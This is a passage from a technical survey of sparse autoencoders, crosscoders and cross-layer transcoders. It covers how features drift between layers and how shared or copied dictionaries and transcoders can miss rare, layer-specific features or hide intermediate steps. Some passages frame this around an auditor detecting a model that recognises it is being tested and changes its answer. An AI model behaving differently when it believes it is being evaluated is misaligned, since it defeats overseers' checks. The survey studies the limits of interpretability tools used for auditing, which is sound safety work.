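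They also tested whether the matches were causal by removing the predecessor from the model's activations and checking whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. But when a latent had several active predecessors, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. In many cases, a latent with no active predecessor was as likely to stay on as to switch off, so the matching had missed some of its causes.

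In one of their examples, they traced a latent for particle physics back through the model and found drift within the same topic. At layer 7, the latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with its closest match in the previous residual stream, but 0.82 with a latent about datasets and measurements in that layer's small network. After another such change at layer 17, the chain moves from experiments towards theory. A single shared latent labelled "particle physics" could cover the whole chain, and an auditor would then see no sign that the model had done anything at layers 7 or 17.

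These studies differ on where features change most. In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found the most turnover in later layers, whereas the two studies of Gemma 2 found more continuity there. The models and measures differ, so I don't think we can yet name a part of the network where sharing a dictionary between layers is generally safe.

### How much of the mismatch is noise?

Some of the mismatch between layers would exist even if the features did not change. As the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) suggests, two SAEs can disagree when only their random starting weights differ. To interpret a figure such as 80%, we would need to know how many latents fail to match between two SAEs trained on the same layer.

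In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of disagreement in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a small model trained on children's stories. They ranked latents by energy, the average square of a latent's activation, which is low if the latent fires rarely or weakly. The low-energy latents that held about 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the measured difference between SAEs, while the high-energy latents that held half of the energy accounted for only 16% to 29%. So the latents that are hardest to match between SAEs contribute little to the reconstruction, and latents for rare features are likely to be among them.

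The same paper proves that latents with similar directions need not have similar activity, or the reverse. Two latents with identical directions may never fire on the same token, for example if one SAE uses the direction only in fiction and another uses it only in news. It is also possible for two latents to always fire together but have perpendicular directions. This second case is a problem for sharing a dictionary across layers, because if a feature's direction changes between layers, one fixed decoder direction can't reconstruct it at both, even if its latents at the two layers correlate perfectly. Matching latents by activity therefore measures a different part of cross-layer drift than matching them by weights.

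Rare features are hard to trace by either method. Balcells and colleagues warn that a correlation may be spurious if the two features fire together fewer than about ten times. A feature that fires on one token in a million would fire only about ten times in their whole sample.

### Training only on what is new

Before training the SAE, *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate what a layer inherits from what it adds. With h as the activation at an earlier layer and h′ as the activation at a later one, its residualized SAE works as follows.

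1. Find the matrix A and constant offset c that make Ah + c as close as possible to h′ on average. This is called an affine map, and they fit it on 500,000 tokens.
2. Subtract the prediction, which leaves r = h′ − (Ah + c).
3. Train the later layer's SAE on r instead of h′.
4. To rebuild h′, apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction ĥ and add the new SAE's output r̂, which gives ĥ′ = Aĥ + c + r̂.

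The first layer in the chain has no earlier layer to draw on, so its SAE is trained in the ordinary way. On Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues trained SAEs at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, each with 65,536 latents, of which between 40 and 320 could be active. The residualized SAEs explained 0.780 to 0.864 of the variance in the original activations, compared with 0.823 to 0.902 for ordinary SAEs.

They nevertheless preserved the model's predictions better at every setting when each SAE received clean activations from an unmodified run and the reconstructions replaced the originals at all four layers. With 320 latents active, cross-entropy was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. The comparison between the two kinds of SAE slightly favors the residualized ones, because their reconstruction at layer 18 uses active latents from all four layers. At this setting, that is up to 1,280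 latents, while the ordinary SAE at layer 18 uses 320.

The advantage is less consistent when the replacements are chained, so that each SAE receives activations already altered by earlier replacements. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents, but residualized SAEs overtook them at 160 and 320 active latents. Poduval and colleagues explain that the map can't restore information that an earlier SAE in the chain failed to encode. On Gemma 2 9B, where they tested only 160 active latents, chained replacement raised cross-entropy by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualized SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones.

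Residualized SAEs were also worse for removing a misleading cue from a classifier by switching off a few latents without damaging the useful signal. Ordinary SAEs had the higher average score in all eight comparisons on Pythia. So subtracting the inherited part may make some latents less suitable for intervention, even if it makes the set as a whole better for prediction.

Much of a later activation was predictable from an earlier one in the experiment, so separate SAEs probably do spend many latents relearning the same things. But the affine map used for the prediction can turn and stretch every direction, and a shared SAE has no such map. Two layers could therefore be perfectly predictable from each other and still need different dictionaries. Predictability supports transferring a dictionary, particularly if the map is first used to adjust its directions, more than it supports sharing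 one unchanged.

### What high similarity leaves open

A layer can add something important and remain very similar to the one before it. Suppose that a layer combines two features it receives, "this conversation is a test" and "the user wants something forbidden", into a new feature that is on only when both are. If each of the two is on for a fraction p of tokens, independently of the other, the best linear prediction of the new feature from both of them explains

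2p / (1 + p)

of its variance. For p of one in a hundred, that is about 2%. The other 98% is new at this layer, although both ingredients were already there.

The new feature is on for only one token in ten thousand, so by the p × s rule it barely affects how predictable the layer looks. If it carries a tenth of the activation's variance when it is on, an affine map that would otherwise explain 90% of the variance would explain 89.999%. The average angle between activations, which Group-SAE uses to decide which layers to group, would change just as little. Training on the residual helps because the feature's share of the remaining 10% of the variance is ten times as large, but that share is still only 0.0001, which is too small to show in most reported scores.

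Tests of the model's output have the same weakness. Balagansky and colleagues skipped a layer of Gemma 2 by taking the latents active before the layer and decoding them with the matched latents from after it. From layer 10 onwards, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse on average. But at those layers, using the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well, so the result mainly shows that the model can usually do without one layer's contribution. The test also used only about 300,000 tokens, too few to include most very rare features.

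High similarity between layers is therefore a good reason to expect duplicated latents, but it doesn't show that the new part of each layer is unimportant. An auditor who wants to know where a model forms a judgement is looking for that new part. These studies all used general text, code or simple stories, so whether safety-relevant features drift more or less than ordinary ones has not been measured.

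## What is lost when one dictionary serves several layers?

A dictionary shared by several layers loses little on average, at least in the small models where researchers have tested one. The tests don't show whether it keeps features that exist at only one of those layers, and its training gives some reason to expect that it drops them. Other designs give each latent a different direction at every layer. They better suit features whose direction changes from layer to layer, but they can make a computation that took the model several steps look like a single early step.

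### How Group-SAE decides which layers to share

Ghilardi and colleagues group layers by the angle between their activations. If a token has activations x and y at two layers, the angular distance between them is

d = arccos(cosine similarity of x and y) / π

This is 0 for identical directions, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. They averaged it over 10 million tokens for every pair of layers and then grouped all the layers except the last:

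1. Put each layer in a group of its own.
2. Take the distance between two groups to be the distance between their two least similar layers.
3. Merge the two closest groups, and repeat until G groups remain.

The rule in step 2, known as complete linkage, prevents groups from growing into long chains of layers. Each layer resembles the next, so a rule based only on the most similar layers of two groups could put the whole model in one group, even though its early and late layers have little in common.

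To choose G, they take the largest distance within each group and average these distances over the groups. They call the result AMAD, for average maximum angular distance, and use the smallest G that brings it below 0.2. Pythia-410M, for example, has an AMAD of 0.202 with eight groups and 0.187 with nine, so they use nine. At this threshold, no group in any of their three models has more than four layers.

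Layers in the same group can still differ a good deal. A distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees, at which about 35% of one activation's squared length is perpendicular to the other. Groups with only one layer also lower the average, because they count as zero. The grouping for Pythia-160M has an AMAD of 0.179, but one of its six groups contains a single layer, and the other five average about 0.21.

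Ghilardi and colleagues chose 0.2 because reconstruction worsened faster above it. They found this turning point in the same three models on which they report their results, so it may differ in other models.

### What sharing cost on three Pythia models

Every SAE in the experiment, shared or separate, trained on a billion activations. The Group-SAEs had an FVU about 0.015 higher than separate SAEs of the same width, and a cross-entropy increase about 0.62 percentage points higher. This implies that the separate SAEs had an FVU of roughly 0.09 to 0.17, so sharing added between 9% and 16% to the reconstruction error.

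Ghilardi and colleagues also compared three ways of using the same amount of compute: groups chosen by AMAD, the same number of groups but with layers divided almost equally among them, and a narrower SAE at every layer.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Published compute saving | 42.5% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| FVU: groups chosen by AMAD | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.182 |
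| FVU: evenly sized groups | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.189 |
| FVU: narrower SAEs | 0.115 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| Cross-entropy increase: groups chosen by AMAD | 6.01% | 5.94% | 6.43% |
| Cross-entropy increase: evenly sized groups | 5.40% | 6.01% | 6.63% |
| Cross-entropy increase: narrower SAEs | 7.37% | 7.10% | 8.10% |

The published savings seem slightly too high because they are based on only one SAE per group. The last layer is not in any group and needs its own SAE, because its reconstruction error followed a different pattern. Including that SAE reduces the savings to about 35%, 50% and 48%.

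Group-SAEs beat narrower SAEs with the same total number of latents on both scores in all three models. On Pythia-1B, six Group-SAEs with 32,768 latents each and sixteen narrower SAEs with 12,288 each both total 196,608. A Group-SAE therefore has almost three times as many latents to use at any one layer, which helps if neighbouring layers can use the same ones.

Choosing the groups by angle matters less for the model's predictions than for FVU. Evenly sized groups had about the same FVU as narrower SAEs but kept most of the advantage on cross-entropy. On Pythia-160M, they did better than the groups chosen by AMAD.

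Automated interpretability scores were also about the same for shared and separate SAEs. But Ghilardi and colleagues sampled only 64 latents from each SAE, or 0.2% to 0.5% of the dictionary. They collected examples from 10 million tokens of text and wrote each latent's description from ten snippets on which it fires. A latent that fires on one token in a million would fire about ten times in that text, so the description alone would use up nearly all the examples.

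Another test comes closer to measuring what a Group-SAE leaves out. It matches each latent in a separate SAE to the most similar direction in each Group-SAE, then averages the similarities. As expected, the average was highest for the group that contained the separate SAE's layer. The individual similarities would be more useful to an auditor because they would show which latents have no close match and how often those latents fire.

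The experiment did not test rare features separately. It used three models from one family, none with more than about a billion parameters, and all the text came from the Pile. Ghilardi and colleagues list other model families, other datasets and a larger study of interpretability as future work.

### Why a feature found at one layer could suffer most

The training method suggests that a Group-SAE is most likely to miss features that exist at only one layer of its group, though this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. A Group-SAE draws each training activation from a random layer of its group. If the group has s layers (s is not the share of variance here, as it was in the earlier rule), a feature that fires on a fraction p of tokens but exists at only one layer appears in only p/s of the training examples.

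On Pythia-1B, one of the groups has four layers. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a million and exists at only one of the four. In a billion training activations, it would appear about 1,000 times for an SAE trained on that layer alone, but about 250 times for the Group-SAE. A feature that exists at all four layers would still appear about 1,000 times.

Training on four times as much text would bring the one-layer feature back to 1,000 examples, but it would use up the saving and leave the feature's share of the examples unchanged. A latent for this feature would still reduce the average error by only a quarter as much as it would in a separate SAE, while a latent for a feature found at all four layers would reduce it by as much as before. The one-layer feature is therefore less likely to get a latent, however long training lasts.

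A shared dictionary may also have too few latents. If four separate dictionaries have 32,768 latents each, and half of each dictionary's latents have equivalents at all four layers while the rest are unique to one layer, then together they contain 16,384 + 4 × 16,384 = 81,920 different latents. One Group-SAE with 32,768 latents can hold 40% of them. The true overlap is unknown, and a small rise in FVU doesn't rule out a large loss of latents.

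The main counterargument is that sharing a dictionary gives features common to the whole group more training examples. If the compute for one Group-SAE were split among four separate SAEs of the same width, each could train on only 250 million activations. A feature that occurs once per million activations at a layer would then appear 250 times in that layer's training data. In the Group-SAE's training data, it would appear 1,000 times if it exists at all four layers and 250 times if it exists at only one. Sharing would therefore give a one-layer feature no fewer examples than separate training with the same compute.

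The comparison with narrower SAEs is harder to settle by arithmetic. Each narrower SAE trained on the full billion activations from its own layer, so the one-layer feature would appear 1,000 times in its training data, but the SAE has fewer latents available to represent it. The Group-SAE's better FVU doesn't show which of the two would learn the feature.

There may be few features that exist at only one layer, which also weakens the argument. Ghilardi and colleagues found that most latents in a Group-SAE peaked at one layer but were also active at its neighbours, especially in the larger models. Latents that peaked at the first or last layer of a group were more specific to that layer. If a feature forms at the third layer of a four-layer group and then persists, it is half as common in the group's training data as in data from a single layer where it is present. If it forms at the last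 layer, it is a quarter as common, but it is present throughout the next group, whose dictionary may well learn it. An auditor would then find the feature, but at least one layer later than where it forms.

A shared dictionary is most likely to lose features that last for only a layer or two and features that change direction between layers. Checking for such losses would take fairly little work because Ghilardi and colleagues released their SAEs. Someone could sort the latents of the separate SAEs by how often they fire and how many layers have an equivalent, then look for each one in the Group-SAE.

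### Crosscoders let a feature change direction

A crosscoder, a design from Anthropic, also uses one set of latents for several layers, but each latent has a separate direction at every layer. It reads all the layers at once. With x₁ to x_L as the activations of one token at L layers, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute

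z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + … + E_Lx_L + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + cₗ

A single list z now describes the token at every layer. A latent differs between layers only in the direction and length of its column in each Dₗ, and a longer column means the latent contributes more at that layer. A crosscoder treats two occurrences as the same feature if they occur on the same tokens, whereas a multi-layer SAE does so if they have the same direction.

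A crosscoder is meant to remove duplicate latents across layers. In an illustration by Lindsey and colleagues, two features combine to form a third, and all three persist for several layers. Separate SAEs need 13 latents to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder needs three. This leaves fewer latents to label, but training a crosscoder with F latents on L layers takes as much compute as training L separate SAEs with F latents each. On an 18-layer model with large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

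Lindsey and colleagues also tried to save compute by limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, and no window size offered an especially good compromise between loss and compute. A crosscoder with a limited window performed about as well as a smaller unrestricted one that took the same compute to train.

Their results also bear on Group-SAEs. Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but changed substantially even between layers where the latents remained strong. A dictionary with fixed directions can't follow these changes, so it would have to use more latents or reconstruct activations less accurately.

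A latent may depend on fewer layers than its column lengths suggest. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *fmxcoders* by setting one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input and recording how much each latent's value changed. They tested eight middle layers of four models, the largest of which was Gemma 2 2B. Judged by column length, the average latent was spread over more than seven of the eight layers, but its value depended on only about two. Standard crosscoders also did worse than separate SAEs in probing tests.

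Demou and colleagues propose a version that builds every latent's directions from a common set of patterns and randomly hides whole layers during training. It cut the squared error by 25% to 50%, overtook separate SAEs in the probing tests and roughly doubled the number of layers on which a latent depends. But hiding layers works by penalising latents that depend on a single layer. In their examples, these latents mostly detected surface patterns such as digits and punctuation, so losing them may not matter much. An auditor looking for a feature that exists at only one layer would still want to know whether the penalty removes it.

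### Cross-layer transcoders trace computations

Crosscoders describe what is present at each layer. To show how a model computes something, Anthropic uses a related design called a cross-layer transcoder. It replaces the MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each layer, which is the small network that follows the attention step. An ordinary transcoder reads what goes into one MLP and predicts what comes out, using a few active latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent still reads from one layer, but it can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write this as

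aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ

where xₗ is the residual stream that layer l reads, aₗ holds the values of the latents that read it, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of the layer's MLP.

This design also takes a lot of compute and memory, because each layer needs one decoder matrix for itself and another for every later layer. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with 65,536 latents at each layer. Its 136 decoder matrices hold about 18 billion weights, while the model itself has about one billion. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and the activations would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression.

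Cross-layer transcoders do make explanations simpler. Researchers use latents to draw a graph of how a prompt leads to an output, with arrows showing which latents activate which. With a separate transcoder at each layer, the same concept may appear many times in a row. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven steps, all of them latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with latents at layer 1. The average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

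The cross-layer transcoder also left less of the computation in reconstruction error. Its replacement score, the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes only through latents, was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for separate transcoders with the same total number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues add that long chains of duplicates are fragile, because one missing latent can make it impossible to trace a concept further back.

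On the Copenhagen prompt, the separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen activating one for Denmark, and the two concepts then reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. The researchers acknowledge that if the model really works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to its mechanism.

### How two steps can look like one

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that such omissions are a result of the training objective. They demonstrate this with a tiny model whose workings they set by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 for true or −1 for false, and it has to decide whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer computes

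e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are true and the others are false, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If only a is true, then e is 1, and f, g, h and i are 0. The model always takes two steps because the second layer uses only the first layer's output.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents for each layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer latents and no second-layer latents. Four of the eight each activated for one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time. The other four activated when one of the pairs failed the test.

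The resulting graph leads straight from the inputs to the answer, which wrongly implies that the model doesn't need e, f, g and h. If the second layer can't read those four values, the model can no longer find the answer. Separate transcoders trained on the same data kept both steps, and their second-layer latents read only those four values.

Training favours the shortcut because of how it measures sparsity. Using another latent at a later layer adds to the number of active latents, but having an active latent write to another layer does not. The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues accounts for the length of a latent's decoder directions, but it first joins them into one long vector, so writing to many layers adds little to the penalty. For example, nine directions of length 1 make a vector of length √9 = 3, and the penalty depends on this 3 rather than the total of 9.

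Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had already noted a difference between these two ways of measuring length. For crosscoders, they added up the lengths for the separate layers, but recommended the joined version when finding layer-specific features is unimportant. Lange and colleagues suggested adding up the lengths in cross-layer transcoders too, but had not tried it. A reader who had tried this on a Qwen 3 model replied that it made little difference to how active latents were spread over the layers.

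The shortcut is unusually easy in the toy model because four latents can memorise the four combinations of inputs that lead to a true answer. With ten pairs instead of two, there would be 1,024 such combinations, while the model's own method would need only 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second. Lange and colleagues accept that memorising every case may be impossible in a real language model, which would push a transcoder towards the true intermediate steps.

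Readers of the post also questioned how much the result matters. One pointed out that a single layer can compute the same function. Another cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for an example of this in the toy model. For a safety audit, the intermediate step can matter even when the predictions are right, because an auditor may want to know whether a model first judged that it was being tested and then changed its answer, or just responded to particular words in the prompt.

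### Does this happen in real models?

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2 small by training a cross-layer transcoder and a set of separate transcoders in matching ways. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the number hardly varied across the separate transcoders.

They then traced several dozen prompts through Gemma 2 2B. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution to the model's top prediction came from latents in the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders the contribution built up evenly through the model. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so some of the difference may come from their training methods.

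The most detailed case concerns the MIT license, a standard software license that Gemma 2 2B can recite. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Separate transcoders contained some latents for words like "sell" and others that fired on lists of present-tense verbs and made another such verb more likely. Suppressing the verb-list latents made the model predict "selling" instead. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and on none of 20 other prompts, and suppressing them had a similar effect on an invented license.

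The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent of the latents for present-tense verbs. Its graph led mostly from individual words to the prediction, which suggests that the model had simply memorised the text. The graph from the separate transcoders suggests that the model uses general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorised correction. The two graphs would lead an auditor to different conclusions about how the model might behave on text it had never seen.

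Suppressing the latents changed the model's output in the expected way, so the separate transcoders probably capture something the model uses. But they may still misrepresent the rest of the computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests separate transcoders for Gemma 3 against the MLPs they replace.

For six such sets, the paper (2026) compares how a small change in an MLP's input affects the MLP's output and the transcoder's output. In late layers, the transcoders matched the MLPs less well than a simple selection of the MLPs' own neurons did, with cosine similarity lower by 0.1 to 0.2. Disagreement between the two kinds of transcoder is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

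Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar check on their own method. They changed the activity of latents and compared the effects in the real model with those in the graph's version. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. They therefore treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses that researchers should test by intervening in the model.

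The shift towards early layers also doesn't always happen. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on image models. For tokens that represent image patches, the transcoders rebuilt each layer's output mainly from latents at the same layer. They drew on many earlier layers only for the token that summarises the whole image. Images may involve fewer features that persist from layer to layer, so this result doesn't rule out the problem in language models.

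### Spreading active latents across layers

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made cross-layer transcoders more accurate by letting the number of active latents vary between layers. They ranked the latents of all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B together and kept the 360 highest for each token. The fraction of variance unexplained was 0.271, compared with 0.276 for a version that kept ten latents at every layer, which gives the same total, and 0.322 for the usual JumpReLU version, which used 452 latents per token. The new method also had the highest replacement score, at 0.617, compared with 0.577 for the fixed allocation and 0.589 for JumpReLU.

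These scores don't rule out skipped steps. The replacement score falls when influence passes through reconstruction error. The transcoder in the toy model had no reconstruction error, so it would score a perfect 1 even though it left out the second step. Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether their graphs follow the model's own intermediate steps.

The allocation Zhuo and colleagues found does fit part of the argument by Lange and colleagues. Most of the extra latents went to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, but early layers also received more than their difficulty would suggest. Layer 3 had 13.8 active latents on average, while layer 36 had 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain that early latents can write to every later layer with little overhead, and so handle part of the reconstruction for the last layers.

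The new rule improved reconstruction at 27 layers and worsened it at the last nine, by up to 2.2 percentage points of FVU. Reconstruction improved on average across the model, but an auditor who wants to know what the model does just before it answers will find fewer latents and a less accurate reconstruction in those last layers.

Another version shares its active latents across all the tokens in a training batch as well as across layers. After training there is no batch, so each latent needs a fixed threshold, estimated from the batches in which it fired. Zhuo and colleagues point out that this estimate is too high because latents tend to fire in bursts, so it comes from the text on which a latent was most active. The error is largest for rare latents. With these thresholds, the average number of active latents fell from 360 to 289 and FVU rose from 0.270 to 0.290. The latent for a rare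 feature can therefore fail to fire during an audit even though the dictionary learned that feature in training.

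## What does a dictionary inherit from the layer or model it was copied from?

A copied dictionary keeps many of its original latents, often with their old meanings, and it can reach good average scores after training on a tenth of the usual text. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether it also learns the features that are new in the layer or model it was copied to.

Researchers can reuse an SAE by applying it unchanged to another layer or model, which takes no training, or by training a copy further, which is called transferred initialization. An unchanged SAE can't gain a latent for a new feature, and a fine-tuned one can only do so if training pushes some latent to change. The natural standard for both is an SAE trained from scratch on the destination layer or model, although two such SAEs also differ from each other more than one might expect.

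### Copying to a neighbouring layer

The main experiment on copying between layers is in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, who also developed Group-SAE. They trained an SAE with 6,144 latents from scratch on a billion tokens for each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. They then copied SAEs to the next layer and to the previous one, and trained the copies on up to 500 million tokens.

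Before this extra training, a copied SAE could rebuild only some of what a neighbouring layer held, and it did better on the layer before its own than on the layer after. That makes sense if most of a layer's features are still in the residual stream one layer later, because an SAE's training data then includes features from the layer before its own. Ghilardi and colleagues warn that unchanged SAEs may not be reliable enough for practical use.

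Further training closed most of the gap. For each copy, they report

(fine-tuned − unchanged) / (from scratch − unchanged)

where each term is a score for how well the model still predicts text with the reconstruction in place. A result of 0 means that fine-tuning achieved nothing, and 1 means that the copy caught up with an SAE trained from scratch. After 100 million tokens, a tenth of the full run, the median layer was at 0.95 for forward copies and 0.94 for backward ones. After 500 million, both medians were just above 0.97.

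Ghilardi and colleagues conclude that the copies match or beat SAEs trained from scratch. That is true of their averages over layers, but the averages don't all cover the same layers, since layer 0 has no forward copy and the last layer has no backward one. Only 4 of the 22 individual copies scored above 1, both after 100 million tokens and after 500 million. The two lowest scores, 0.38 and 0.44 in the middle of the model, matter less than they seem to because the unchanged SAE was already almost as good as a new one there, which left the copy very little gap to close.

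The saving depends on how many SAEs still need full training. The paper proposes training an SAE from scratch on every other layer and copying each one to a neighbouring layer. If full training takes 1 billion tokens per SAE and each copy gets a tenth of that, the 12 layers of Pythia-160M need 6 × 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 6.6 billion tokens instead of 12 billion, a saving of 45%. If each copy gets half as many tokens as full training, the saving is 25%. Elsewhere the paper reports 42% fewer training steps for forward copies and 46% fewer for backward ones. None of these figures includes the compute needed to run the model and collect activations.

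This plan can save at most half of the training. Training a single SAE from scratch and deriving all the others from it would save more, but that would require copying copies or copying across many layers at once. The experiment fine-tuned only copies that had moved by one layer.

The copies' latents also did well in two tests. On three small tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, Ghilardi and colleagues kept only the latents that mattered most and set the others to their average values. The model performed better with the copies' latents than with those of SAEs trained from scratch. People who read through 32 latents from each SAE found about as many interpretable ones in the copies as in the SAEs trained from scratch. But 32 latents are only 0.5% of a dictionary, and the tasks use ordinary grammar and arithmetic, so neither test would show whether a copy lacked a rare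 feature.

### Feature Transfer

Fine-tuning changes a latent's weights but not its position in the list, so latent 949 of a copy can be compared with latent 949 of the original. Ghilardi and colleagues looked at the tokens on which each latent fired most strongly and the output tokens it made most and least likely, and found that many latents had kept their meanings. For example, latent 949 of the SAE for layer 8 had recognisable counterparts at the same position in the copies for layers 7 and 9. The paper calls this Feature Transfer and reports that it was most common among the most interpretable latents.

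The layers may share these features, in which case a copied dictionary that keeps a useful latent just doesn't have to relearn it. The latents' good performance on the three tasks fits this explanation.

Latents may also stay where they started. Training moves a latent only when the move lowers the loss, and moving one that already reconstructs a common feature fairly well could raise it. To represent a feature that is new at the layer, some latent would have to stop representing its current feature, or a dead latent would have to start firing. Ghilardi and colleagues warn that Feature Transfer may stop a copy from learning features specific to its new layer.

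The settings make this more likely for rare features. Training on 100 million tokens was enough for good average scores, but a feature that fires on one token in a million appears only about 100 times in that data. The fine-tuning runs also used a third of the original learning rate, so each example moved the weights less.

Feature Transfer would occur under either explanation, so observing it doesn't show which one is right. A useful control would be to count how many of the source SAE's latents also have a counterpart in an SAE trained from scratch at the next layer. If nearly all do, the copy has inherited features that belong at that layer. Ghilardi and colleagues left this control out because latents in separately trained SAEs have no common order, which makes the comparison much larger.

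They measured how similar each copy was to a scratch-trained SAE for the same layer by finding the closest direction for each latent and averaging the cosine similarities. The average fell with depth and dropped sharply at the last layer, where they advise caution. This could mean that copies miss more of the new features in later layers, but not all of the difference is a loss, because scratch-trained SAEs don't match each other either.

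### How different are two dictionaries trained from scratch?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents between the two SAEs and counted a match as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

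Training more SAEs didn't remove the difference. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These latents tended to fire less often and were harder to describe on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 in a detection test. Its closest match in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, often in languages other than English. So a dictionary can lack an interpretable latent even when it was trained without shortcuts.

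Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They measured how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared in the other runs, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

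The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing them barely affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Average scores would therefore be of little use for checking whether a copied dictionary has the same unstable latents as a new one. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable latents more often represented phrases and broader meanings. This is mildly reassuring for an auditor, who is usually looking for a concept rather than a word fragment. But even the unstable latents fired about 1,800 times as often as a feature that appears once in a million tokens, so we can't infer from this result how stable a latent for such a rare feature would be.

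When a latent fails to reappear, that also doesn't necessarily mean information is missing. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrate this with artificial activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features could point anywhere, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly every time. For the features in the plane, a latent from one run had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another, because each SAE divided the plane differently. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs also lay in much the same part of the activation space. That supports the same explanation for real models, though it doesn't show that every unstable latent arises this way.

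In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the connections between latents. An attribution graph records how strongly each latent at one layer affects the latents at the next. Li trained SAEs with six seeds for two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and tried to reconstruct the graph for one seed from the graph for another. Pairing latents one to one recovered 22% of the graph, measured by the squared size of its entries. Writing each latent's weights as a combination of a few latents from the other seed recovered 57%. Only 20% of the decoder directions had a single matching direction in the other seed.

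Much of what one dictionary captures with a single latent is therefore present in another, but spread across several latents. An auditor who reads latents one at a time may still miss a concept in the second dictionary, because that dictionary may have no single latent that fits the concept's label.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection from the same random seed. The matching latents that Balagansky and colleagues found between layers of Gemma 2 may therefore be partly due to the shared starting weights. If a shared random start can make two dictionaries more alike, a shared trained start should do so even more, so the similarity between a copied dictionary and its source is weak evidence that the two layers share the same features.

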